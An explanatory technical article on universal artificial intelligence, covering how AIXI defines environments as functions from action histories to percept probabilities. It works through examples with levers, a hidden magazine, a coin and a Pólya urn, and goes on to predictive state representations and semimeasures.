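# Environments as functions from action histories to percepts in universal artificial intelligence

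## What is an environment in the theory of AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in a world it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, and the theory built around it is called universal artificial intelligence. AIXI combines two older ideas. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff first published in 1964, predicts how a sequence will continue by weighing all computable explanations of the data so far, with more weight on simpler ones. Sequential decision theory determines which actions bring the most reward on average when the probabilities of their results are known. When those probabilities are unknown, AIXI uses a version of Solomonoff's predictor in their place. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so researchers treat AIXI as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses it as the upper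 limit of a scale of machine intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

In the theory of AIXI, an environment is a rule that gives, for every sequence of actions an agent might take, the probability of every sequence of inputs the agent might then receive. The theory has no separate description of things like the objects in a room and their positions. Much of what researchers can prove about AIXI depends on this definition, which also makes several questions hard to pose.

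### Actions, percepts and histories

In each cycle t, the agent outputs an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and usually a numerical reward r_t. Theorists mostly assume that the sets of possible actions and percepts are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) concedes that dividing time into steps seems unnatural for a robot, since the physical world changes continuously, but points out that the robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies.

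The history h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 … a_t e_t is the record of actions and percepts so far, and h_0 is the empty history before the first cycle. A policy π gives a probability π(a | h) for each next action a after each possible history h, and these probabilities can depend on the entire history. A policy is deterministic if it always gives a single action probability 1. It must be defined even for histories that never occur, just as a complete chess strategy includes replies to moves the opponent never makes.

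### From functions to probabilities

The simplest environments involve no chance. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and such an environment as two Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share two tapes. The agent writes its action on one, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads that percept before it writes its next action. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

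Seen from the agent's side, the environment amounts to a function q from action sequences to percept sequences:

q(a_1:t) = e_1:t

Here a_1:t is short for a_1 a_2 … a_t, and likewise for e. The function doesn't need percepts as inputs because, without chance in the environment, the earlier actions determine the earlier percepts. The first k percepts may depend only on the first k actions. Hutter calls functions with this property chronological. A function that returned a coin in cycle 1 exactly when the agent was going to pull the left lever in cycle 2 would not be chronological.

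To bring in chance, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the report of 2000, puts a probability on each deterministic function and adds up. The probability of the percepts e_1:t, given the actions a_1:t, is the total probability of all functions q for which q(a_1:t) = e_1:t. One can read this in two ways. Perhaps nature really draws lots, or perhaps a single function is the true one and the probabilities express ignorance about which. The mathematics is the same in both cases. In today's notation the result is

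ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t),

the probability that the percepts e_1:t come out if the actions a_1:t go in. The Greek letter ν (nu) stands for any environment, and μ (mu) for the true one.

A small case shows what such an object contains. Take a machine with two levers, left (L) and right (R), and two possible percepts: a coin (1), which carries reward 1, and nothing (0), which carries reward 0. The right lever pays half the time, whatever has happened before. The left lever pays with probability 0.6 on its first pull. On a second pull it pays with probability 0.2 if the first pull paid, and with probability 0.8 if it did not. For two cycles, this table is the whole environment:

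| Actions a_1, a_2 | Percepts 1, 1 | Percepts 1, 0 | Percepts 0, 1 | Percepts 0, 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1 |
| L, R | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| R, L | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| R, R | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

In Hutter's functional picture, there are 64 chronological functions for two cycles of this machine, because there are four ways to assign first percepts to the two possible first actions and sixteen ways to assign second percepts to the four possible pairs of actions. The entry 0.48 in the first row is the total probability of the sixteen functions that turn the actions L, L into the percepts 1, 0.

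The same number comes out of one-step probabilities, and most authors work with these. Write ν(e_t | h_(t−1) a_t) for the probability of the next percept after a given history and a new action. Then

ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) = ν(e_1 | a_1) · ν(e_2 | a_1 e_1 a_2) · … · ν(e_t | h_(t−1) a_t).

In this entry, the left lever first pays, with probability 0.6, and then fails to pay, with probability 0.8, so the sequence has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Dividing 0.48 by 0.6 recovers the 0.8. Leike therefore treats the two forms as equivalent definitions. They differ only when a history has probability zero, because the division is then undefined.

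The definition is so general because each one-step probability may depend on the entire history. Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assumes a narrower class of environments. In a Markov decision process, for example, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. Even the lever machine is not a Markov decision process, because a coin spoils the next left pull only if it came from the left lever. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter drops the Markov assumption and adds that "we don't talk about states of the environment, only about observations".

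### Why the actions come from outside

In the table, the chance of a coin in cycle 1 is 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60 along the first row and 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 along the second. The two have to agree. Both rows begin with L, and when the first percept arrives the second lever is still untouched. The rows that begin with R agree in the same way, at 0.50. This is the chronological condition for environments with chance. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, state it as follows: if two action sequences are the same up to cycle t, then ν gives the same probabilities to the percepts up to cycle t. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) has it as an equation, in which the sum runs over all possible values of the last percept:

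Σ ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) = ν(e_1:t−1 ‖ a_1:t−1)

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) requires only that the left side be no larger than the right. This allows semimeasures, which are environments whose probabilities may sum to less than 1.

The table's entries add up to 4 because each of its four rows is a probability distribution over percepts. The table doesn't give the probability of any row, so ν is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, and it doesn't specify how likely the agent is to pull the left lever. Leike and Hutter warn readers about this because the traditional name for these objects, "chronological conditional semimeasures", suggests otherwise. An ordinary conditional probability is a ratio of probabilities from a joint distribution, but there is no joint distribution here. In his thesis, Leike changed "conditional" to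 "contextual" for that reason. The double bar in the notation shows that whatever is to its right is supplied as an input.

An agent choosing between two levers has to know what each would do, including the one it will not pull. A function from action histories to percepts covers both. Under a joint distribution over actions and percepts, an action the agent is certain not to take has probability zero, so the probability of a percept given that action is undefined. The function also stays the same whatever policy the agent follows, so one can compare policies in a fixed environment. But AIXI's own predictor is a distribution over percepts and not over actions, and Hutter named this in his 2000 report as one reason it is hard to prove bounds on how much reward the agent collects.

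### Putting a policy and an environment together

A joint distribution does appear once somebody specifies the policy. The probability that policy π in environment ν produces the history h_t is a product in which the two take turns:

ν^π(h_t) = π(a_1 | h_0) · ν(e_1 | a_1) · π(a_2 | h_1) · ν(e_2 | h_1 a_2) · … · π(a_t | h_(t−1)) · ν(e_t | h_(t−1) a_t)

Some of the factors come from the policy and the rest from the environment. The product of the environment's factors is ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t). Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to pick a lever in each cycle. Then every entry in the table is multiplied by 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the sixteen products add up to 1, as a distribution over histories should.

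With a deterministic policy the policy factors are all 0 or 1, so they simply select entries. "Always left" selects the first row. A second policy, "switch after a coin", pulls left first, moves to the right lever if a coin came out and otherwise pulls left again. It selects entries from two rows:

| History under "switch after a coin" | Probability |
|---|---|
| L, 1, R, 1 | 0.30 |
| L, 1, R, 0 | 0.30 |
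| L, 0, L, 1 | 0.32 |
| L, 0, L, 0 | 0.08 |

These four probabilities also add up to 1. Suppose an observer who knows the policy learns only that the second pull was on the right lever. Under ν^π, the probability that the first pull paid a coin is then 1, because this policy switches to the right lever only after a coin. Under ν, given the actions L and R, that probability is still 0.6. The second action is evidence about the first percept only under ν^π, because ν takes actions as inputs.

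The product treats policy and environment alike. A policy turns percepts into actions by the same kind of rule that an environment uses to turn actions into percepts, which Hutter calls a "nice symmetry" in the 2003 exposition. Reward breaks this symmetry because only the agent has the task of collecting a quantity that arrives on its input. Hutter explains the asymmetry by the intended use, in which people will eventually be the environment and want to dictate to the agent what counts as good.

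### Value and the AIXI rule

An agent that looked only at its next reward would do badly at many tasks. Hutter's example is chess with a reward at the end of each won game, where nearly every single move earns nothing. The theory therefore scores a policy by all its future rewards. An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total, so each cycle k gets a weight γ_k, its discount, and the weights have a finite sum. The value of policy π in environment ν, after the history h_(t−1), is

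V_ν^π(h_(t−1)) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …]

where E denotes the average over the ways in which the history may continue, with the probabilities that ν^π gives them, and Γ_t is the sum of the weights from cycle t onwards. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. A common choice is γ_k = γ^k for some fixed number γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 cycles carry all but one per cent of the total weight. Each weight belongs to its cycle for good, and Leike draws the consequence that an agent with the best plan for some future history will still find that plan the best when it gets there.

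For the lever machine, let both cycles have weight 1 and all later ones weight 0. "Always left" earns a coin with probability 0.6 in cycle 1 and 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 in cycle 2, so its value is (0.6 + 0.44)/2 = 0.52. "Switch after a coin" earns one with probability 0.6 and then 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62, so its value is 0.61. Choosing a lever by a fair coin toss in each cycle has value 0.53, slightly better than "Always left". If the second cycle has weight 1/2 instead, the values of the first two policies become about 0.547 and 0.607, and the advantage of switching shrinks.

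Working backwards from the second pull shows that no policy does better here than switching after a coin. If a first pull of the left lever paid, the right lever is now worth 0.5 coins on average and the left only 0.2. If it did not pay, the left lever is worth 0.8 and the right 0.5. Starting with the left lever is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.22 coins on average over the two cycles. If the agent starts with the right lever, the left is the better second pull whether or not the first paid, and the average total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. This calculation, called expectimax, alternates between taking the best action and averaging over percepts. Under the usual assumptions (finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, discounts with a finite sum), every environment has an optimal policy.

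All this takes the table as known. AIXI does not know it, and runs the same calculation on a weighted average of many tables. Its rule takes one line:

a_t = argmax_a V_ξ^∗(h_(t−1) a)

After the history h_(t−1), the agent takes the action a with the largest V_ξ^∗, choosing either if two actions tie. The star denotes the highest value that any policy can reach once the agent has taken a. The letter ξ (xi) denotes the universal mixture, ξ(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) = Σ w_ν ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t), a sum over a very large class of environments ν, each with a positive prior weight w_ν. The mixture is itself an environment in the sense defined above, so the existing theory of value applies to it.

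AIXI sets the weights using Kolmogorov complexity. A program is a finite string of bits that tells a machine what to compute, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if it is given the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes one chosen universal machine print x and then halt. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program prints it, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. AIXI gives each environment ν a weight w_ν proportional to 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

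### Where the definition comes from

The 2000 report already has all the main parts but uses different letters, with y for actions, x for percepts and c for "credit", later called reward. It defines the environment in two ways, first as a probability distribution over deterministic functions and then as a probability of percepts given actions. Hutter shows that both definitions lead to the same best agent. He writes out the proof for a short case and leaves the general proof, which is similar, to the reader. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) uses the second definition, and later work has mostly followed the book. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which describes a version of the agent that a computer can run, uses one definition for both the true environment and the agent's model of it.

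The definition is still in use. Wyeth and Hutter keep it while replacing reward with more general goals. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent that predicts its own future rewards directly and never models its environment, but they still use the same map from a history and an action to probabilities of percepts to state the problem and prove their theorems. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) start from the standard definition but depart from it. They call an agent under that definition "decoupled" from its environment, and their own agents assign probabilities to their own actions as well as to percepts.

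## What happens to the hidden state of the world?

Suppose the lever machine contains a magazine that is either loaded or empty, and that starts out loaded with probability 0.6. The left lever pays exactly when the magazine is loaded. After a left pull, the magazine is loaded with probability 0.2 if the pull paid and 0.8 if it didn't. The right lever pays with probability 0.5 and doesn't affect the magazine. These rules reproduce all sixteen entries of the table. The entry 0.48, for example, is the probability 0.6 that the magazine starts loaded times the probability 0.8 that it is empty after paying out. But in the theory of AIXI the environment consists only of the table, so the magazine is not part of it.

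### Models with a hidden state

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the complete current state of the world. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the probabilities of the next state likewise depend only on the current state and the action, but the agent sees only percepts that depend on the states. The lever machine with its magazine is a POMDP with two hidden states. Specifying a POMDP requires the probability b_0(s) that the world starts in state s, and the probability p(s′, e | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ and produces percept e.

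*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) gives an example with five positions in a row. The system starts at the far right. The action "float" moves it one position left or right with equal probability, except that a move beyond either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" sends it back to the far right. The percept is 1 if the system was already at the far right when it was reset, and 0 otherwise.

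### Summing over the state

To turn a POMDP into a function from actions to percept probabilities, fix a sequence of actions and a sequence of percepts. Each path s_0, s_1, …, s_t that the hidden state might take has a probability, which is a product of one-step probabilities. Adding up the products for all paths gives

ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) = Σ b_0(s_0) · p(s_1, e_1 | s_0, a_1) · … · p(s_t, e_t | s_(t−1), a_t).

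After the actions float, float, reset, the percepts are 0, 0, 1 if the two floats end at the far right. The floats allow four paths, each with probability 1/4, and two of them end there: the one that tries to move right twice and the one that moves left and then right. So ν(0, 0, 1 ‖ float, float, reset) = 1/2. With three floats, three of the eight paths end at the far right, so the probability of a final 1 is 3/8.

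The result is an environment in the theory's sense because it satisfies the chronological condition. Summing the formula over all values of the last percept e_t and the last state s_t reduces the last factor to 1, which leaves the formula for t − 1 cycles.

The states no longer appear because the sum ran over them, but they still affect the percepts. The chance that a reset returns 1 depends on the number of floats since the previous reset. It is 1 after none, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six, and it keeps falling towards 0.2, the value when all five positions are equally likely. Littman and colleagues point out that no fixed number of recent actions and percepts is enough to predict this exactly. If the position were visible, the next step would depend only on the present, but when it is hidden, the next percept can depend on actions taken arbitrarily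 long ago.

### A coin and an urn

The sum cannot be undone because different hidden worlds can produce the same function. Two processes can illustrate this. The agent has nothing to choose in either, so we can leave out the actions.

In one process, somebody picks a number p uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and makes a coin that lands heads with probability p. The agent then sees the results of repeated tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The other process is a Pólya urn, which starts with one black ball and one red ball. In each cycle, somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same colour. The agent sees 1 for black and 0 for red.

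Here are the probabilities of four possible sequences of three percepts:

| Percepts | Urn | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | ∫ p³ dp = 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 | ∫ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | ∫ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 | ∫ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/12 |

The agreement holds for sequences of any length. For a sequence of n percepts with k ones, the urn's draw probabilities have denominators 2, 3, …, n + 1, since each draw adds a ball. The black draws contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, k and the red draws 1, 2, …, n − k, whatever their order, so the sequence has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!.

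For the coin, the hidden state is p, and the sum over states becomes the integral of p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) from 0 to 1. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) evaluates this integral by multiplying the probability of each sequence by a positive number λ for every head. By the binomial theorem, these weighted probabilities add up to (λp + 1 − p)^n over all sequences of n tosses, and integrating over p gives (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^n)/(n + 1). The coefficient of λ^k is the probability of k heads, so every number of heads from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). The n!/(k!(n − k)!) sequences with k heads are equally likely, so each has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, as before.

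Dividing the probability of the sequence with one more success by that of the sequence so far gives the chance that the next percept is a 1:

ν(1 | k ones in n percepts) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

After three ones in a row it is 4/5, for the coin and the urn alike. The two are one environment.

The coin and the urn have little in common as descriptions of a world. The coin's bias is fixed before the first toss and no toss affects the next, whereas the urn starts with no bias and every draw changes the odds of all later ones. If the first draw had been red instead of black, the urn would have held different balls from then on, but the coin's bias would be the same however the first toss had landed. An observer who has watched every draw knows exactly what is in the urn, but no finite number of tosses reveals the coin's exact bias.

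Even an infinite record of draws would not distinguish the urn from the coin. The textbook proves that the proportion of black balls converges to a limit that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, like the coin's bias. In five simulated runs of 1,000 draws, the proportion hardly moved after the first hundred or so. The long-run frequency of ones could therefore come from the bias the coin was made with or from chance in the urn's early draws. AIXI cannot believe one explanation over the other, because both environments are the same function ν with the same weight w_ν.

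The example is special because the probability of a sequence depends only on how many ones it contains, not on their order. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* uses this property to connect the urn to de Finetti's theorem, which says that every infinite random sequence with the property behaves like tosses of a coin with a random bias. The survey remarks that the property "appears to be a stroke of luck" for the urn. The loss of information doesn't depend on this property.

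To see why, look at what is in the urn after n draws: k + 1 black balls and n − k + 1 red ones. The same two counts contain everything that the tosses have revealed about the coin's bias. The urn is, so to speak, an observer's knowledge of the coin, built out of balls. One can do the same with any POMDP. An observer who knows the model can keep a probability for each hidden state, and these probabilities together are called the belief state. Write b(s | h) for the probability of state s after history h. When the agent takes action a and receives percept e, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

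b(s′ | h a e) = Σ_s b(s | h) · p(s′, e | s, a) / ν(e | h a)

A second world could have this list of probabilities as its actual state. It would produce each percept e with probability ν(e | h a), and then its state would change by the formula above. An observer who knew the rules could work out the state from the history, so nothing would be hidden from them. Yet this second world would give every percept sequence the same probability as the original.

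For the float example, the second world could be a counter of floats since the last reset, combined with a lottery. After three floats, the original system is either at the far right or not, which already determines what a reset would return. In the counter world, the result is determined only at the reset, when the lottery returns 1 with probability 0.375. A function from action histories to percepts cannot distinguish a fact that nobody has seen from a chance event that has not happened yet.

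### When two models count as the same

In the theory of AIXI, two models are behaviourally equivalent if they give every percept sequence the same probability for every sequence of actions. Whether they do depends on which actions and percepts are available. If the agent could also add a red ball to the apparatus, doing so would lower the chance of black in the urn world and change nothing in the coin world, so the two would be different environments. The conversion discards only differences that no available sequence of actions could reveal, even statistically.

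Some theories of computation use a stricter test for whether two models are equivalent. They require a bisimulation, which pairs up the states of the two models so that paired states look alike and lead to paired states. For deterministic models, this requirement adds nothing. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) proves that two such models can produce the same records of actions and observations exactly when a bisimulation links their starting states.

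For POMDPs, which involve chance, *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) counts two states as behaviourally equivalent only if they show the same observation and lead, with the same probabilities, to the same kinds of future behaviour. The coin and the urn are not equivalent by this definition, because after the first toss the coin has one of infinitely many biases, each with a different future, while after the first draw the urn is in one of only two states. AIXI's environments average over these futures, so they keep less of a model's structure than this definition does.

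### The history as a state

Conversely, any environment ν can be treated as an MDP by taking the whole history as the state. In state h, action a leads to state h a e with probability ν(e | h a). This is an MDP because the agent can see the current state, which includes everything that has happened. Leike notes that, in general, no shorter summary of the past is enough for prediction.

*Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) calls the construction "always sufficient but not very useful", since an agent could hardly learn an environment in that form. Ordinary learning methods count how often an action in a given state has led to each result. But *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) points out that "no history ever repeats", so the agent would be in a new state in every cycle and would never have a second case to count.

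The goal in both papers is therefore to find a map φ that sorts histories into a small number of states. The sorted process is an MDP if, for each action, all histories in the same state give the same probabilities for the next state and reward. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the position on the board is a sufficient summary of the history. In classical physics, the locations of all objects at two successive moments roughly suffice, because together they reveal the velocities. The 2014 paper shows that the sorted process need not be an MDP. If each action has approximately the same value for all histories in a state, one can construct an MDP on those states whose solution also approximately solves the original problem. Such states are used to choose actions and may have no counterpart in the mechanism that produces the percepts.

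### States made of predictions

Littman and colleagues proposed another way to define a state without using hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "float, 0, reset, 1". It succeeds if the observations occur when the agent takes the actions, and its probability of success depends on the history so far. A predictive state representation (PSR) uses as its state the success probabilities of a few chosen tests that are enough to calculate the probability of every other test. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) stresses that the actions in a test are interventions and not observations, which is also true of the actions in ν.

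In the float example, five tests are enough: a reset that returns 1 after zero, one, two, three or four floats. Their probabilities start at 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. After a float, each number moves one place to the left, because a test that needed two floats now needs only one. A fixed linear formula supplies the last number. If the formulas can be nonlinear, the first two numbers are enough, because each pair of consecutive numbers, such as 0.5 and 0.375, occurs only once in the series.

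The theory behind this begins with an infinite table that has a row for each history h and a column for each test. Each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after h. The first row, for the empty history, contains the same numbers as ν and determines all the other rows by division. Singh, James and Rudary (2012) insist in *Predictive State Representations* that the table "is the system itself", not a model of it. They regard MDPs, POMDPs and PSRs as just ways to generate the table.

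Singh and colleagues measure the complexity of a system by the rank of its table, which is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be obtained by scaling and adding. A POMDP with k hidden states always produces a table of rank k or less, because each row is an average of k fixed rows, one for each hidden state, weighted by the belief state. The converse is false. They cite a system of rank 3, found by Herbert Jaeger, that a PSR with three tests can reproduce but no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can. The PSR succeeds because its weights may be negative, whereas the weights in a POMDP are probabilities. So in some cases a finite set of hidden states can't be identified from the percepts because no such set could produce them.

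Predictions can also be a much more compact representation than hidden states. Singh and colleagues describe a register of k bits of which the agent sees only the leftmost. The agent can flip that bit or rotate the register in either direction. A POMDP for this system needs 2^k states, one for each setting of the bits, but a non-linear PSR needs predictions for only k + 1 tests. For 20 bits, that is 21 predictions instead of about a million states.

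Littman and colleagues argue that someone who knew the outcomes of all possible tests would know everything about the system. This is true by definition if "system" means the table, but the coin and the urn are a counterexample if it means the apparatus that produces the percepts.

### What the choice gains and what it discards

Because the theory works with percepts alone, it does not need to assume the Markov property, full observability, or ergodicity (roughly, that the agent can always get back to where it was, so no action does permanent damage). It also does not require anyone to decide in advance what the states of an unknown world might be. *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions* (2021) adds that percepts need not be directly connected to states, and describes history-based environments as arguably the most general class. The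 definition has also spread to applied work. *BOFormer* (2025), a learning method for optimising several quantities at once, uses transition probabilities that depend on the history because its rewards do.

The function ν leaves out everything about a world that makes no difference to the percept probabilities. Hutter accepted this openly in the 2002 paper, where he gave up talk of states. He points out in a footnote that research on MDPs and POMDPs usually treats reward as a function of the state, whereas here it is a probabilistic function of the complete history. A goal that concerns the magazine and not the coins then has nothing in ν to refer to. Mechanisms enter only indirectly, because a program that computes ν may simulate one, and the length of the shortest program that computes ν determines its prior weight.

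*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, nevertheless explains AIXI through states. It describes an environment by how a state evolves, how the agent perceives it, and what reward each combination of state transition and action gives. This is easier to picture, and summing over the state turns any such description with computable probabilities into an environment that AIXI considers. But the description contains more than AIXI's hypotheses, which only predict what the agent will perceive given its actions. A reader who takes it literally will wrongly suppose that AIXI compares accounts of what the world is like.

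## Which environments does the agent consider possible?

The universal mixture ξ is a weighted sum over a class of environments, and an environment outside the class gets no weight. AIXI's class contains all computable environments, and also environments with missing probability, because no program can list exactly the computable ones. An environment ν is computable if some program, given actions, percepts and a margin of error, prints ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) to within that margin and then halts. The lever machine, the float example and the Pólya urn are all computable.

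### Why no program can list the computable environments

There are only countably many programs, so a list of the computable environments exists mathematically. But if a program could print this list as ν_1, ν_2, ν_3 and so on, with instructions for computing each environment, then the sum of these environments with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would be a computable mixture. For example, the first ten terms determine the mixture to within a thousandth, because the remaining weights add up to less than that.

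We can now fix the agent's actions and build a sequence of zeros and ones. In each cycle, we compute the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 closely enough to pick one with a probability below 0.6, and make that the next percept. The environment that returns this sequence whatever the agent does is computable, so it must be on the list, say in tenth place with weight 1/1024. The mixture must then give the sequence a probability of at least 1/1024, however long the sequence gets. But each cycle multiplies that probability by less than 0.6, so after 14 cycles it is below 0.6^14, or about 1/1276. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

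*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a universal inductive logic. *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2013) states the result about lists explicitly. It also notes that a program can list all the probability measures that are computable within a fixed time limit. One could build an agent on such a class, but the same argument then produces a computable sequence that takes longer to compute than the limit allows and so lies outside the class.

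### Environments with missing probability

AIXI's class relaxes two requirements. First, a program only has to approximate the probabilities from below. A function is lower semicomputable if some program prints, for each input, a sequence of numbers that never decreases and converges to the function's value. The program doesn't have to show how close the latest number is to that value.

For example, suppose the agent uses the two levers to type in a program, left for 0 and right for 1. The environment returns 0 after each bit until the program is complete. Then it runs the program and returns 1 when the program halts. The probability of this final 1 is either 1 or 0. An algorithm can approximate it from below by starting with 0, running the typed program, and switching to 1 if it halts. But computing the probability would require deciding for every program whether it ever halts, and Alan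 Turing proved that no program can do this.

If the typed program runs forever, the environment never returns another percept. The second relaxation allows for this. Environments in the class need only be semimeasures, which weakens the chronological condition to

Σ ν(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) ≤ ν(e_1:t−1 ‖ a_1:t−1)

for every action a_t. The probability at the start, before any percepts, is at most 1. The difference between the right side and the left is the semimeasure loss at that point, the probability that no further percept comes. AIXI's class, written M, contains all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures.

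A defective lever machine shows how such an environment looks in numbers. Suppose a program simulates the machine correctly, except that when the left lever has just paid and the agent pulls it again, the program gets stuck in an endless loop with probability 1/4. The two rows that begin with a left pull are now:

| Actions a_1, a_2 | Percepts 1, 1 | Percepts 1, 0 | Percepts 0, 1 | Percepts 0, 0 | Sum |
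|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| L, R | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The missing 0.15 is the probability of a coin in cycle 1 (0.6) times the probability of getting stuck (1/4). The chance of a coin in cycle 1 is still 0.60, but the entries in the first row that begin with a coin sum to only 0.45. As Hutter noted in the 2000 report, such a sum can depend on the latest action when probability is missing, but it can't exceed the probability of the history before that action.

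Extending the class from computable environments to M adds only environments with missing probability. Suppose a program approximates ν from below and ν has no missing probability. The true values for the four percept sequences in a row then add up to 1, so once the approximations add up to 0.99, each is at most 0.01 too low. Running the program long enough gives any desired accuracy, so ν is computable. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) uses this argument for sequences without actions.

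### How a program can list the larger class

The 2000 report contains a method for listing M. The method goes through all programs that print a number when given a history and a step number, and treats these numbers as proposed probabilities. Most programs print numbers that don't work as probabilities, so each program's output passes through a filter. The filter starts with zeros everywhere. It accepts new numbers for the percepts that may follow a history and an action only if their sum is no larger than the probability it has already accepted for the history. For instance, if a program outputs 0.7 for a coin and 0.5 for nothing, the filter rejects both because they add up to more than 1.

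For any program, the filtered numbers approximate some chronological semimeasure from below. A program that never proposes anything acceptable yields an environment in which all the probability is missing. The list must also include every environment in M. If an environment loses no probability, though, the values for the next percepts may reach their full sum while the accepted value for the history is still rising towards it, and the filter would then reject them forever. Hutter avoids this by multiplying the proposals at step k by 1 − 1/k. This keeps them slightly below their final values, so the accepted value for the history eventually exceeds their sum.

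This list includes all the computable environments, but no program can identify them, because it would have to determine which of the rising sums eventually reach their upper limit.

Sterkenburg considers semimeasures mainly a formal necessity and doubts that they achieve enough. The mixture over M can be approximated from below, but its predictions cannot. A prediction is one probability divided by another, and while the approximations of both are still rising, their ratio can go up or down. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that, for sequences without actions, these ratios are not lower semicomputable. A program can produce guesses that converge to them, but it can never bound the remaining error. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who accepts an uncomputable predictor might as well use the mixture over all computable measures, which has no missing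 probability and rests on a more natural assumption about the data.

Computability is one reason to prefer the defective class. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* also considers removing from Solomonoff's mixture all programs that eventually stop producing output. For some universal machines, no program can produce guesses that converge to the resulting mixture. A less drastic repair is to rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1. After a coin from the left lever and a second left pull, the defective machine gives the percepts 1 and 0 probabilities of 0.15 and 0.60. Dividing both by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.2 and 0.8, as in the intact machine. Hutter points out that a rescaled mixture can still be approximated, though no longer from below. The usual definition of AIXI does not rescale ξ, and some researchers interpret the missing probability as the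 chance that the agent dies.

### Two ways to build the mixture

The first construction is the weighted sum from AIXI's rule, taken over the list of M with weights w_ν = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below. The weights add up to at most 1 because no complete program in the theory's programming language is the beginning of another. A sequence of random coin tosses therefore begins with at most one complete program, and it begins with a given n-bit program with probability 2^−n.

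An algorithm can approximate ξ from below by running more and more of the listed programs for longer and longer and adding up the weighted results. It can also approximate the weights from below, because finding a shorter program for ν can only raise w_ν. So ξ is lower semicomputable and belongs to M.

The second construction uses a chronological universal machine, which reads a program from one tape and the agent's actions from another. It has to write each percept before it reads the next action. Whenever it needs another bit of the program, somebody tosses a fair coin. The probability of the percepts e_1:t is the probability that the machine writes them when it receives the actions a_1:t:

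ξ(e_1:t ‖ a_1:t) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), summed over all programs q that turn a_1:t into e_1:t.

Here ℓ(q) is the number of bits the machine has read from q by the time it writes e_t. Each environment q is a deterministic function from actions to percepts.

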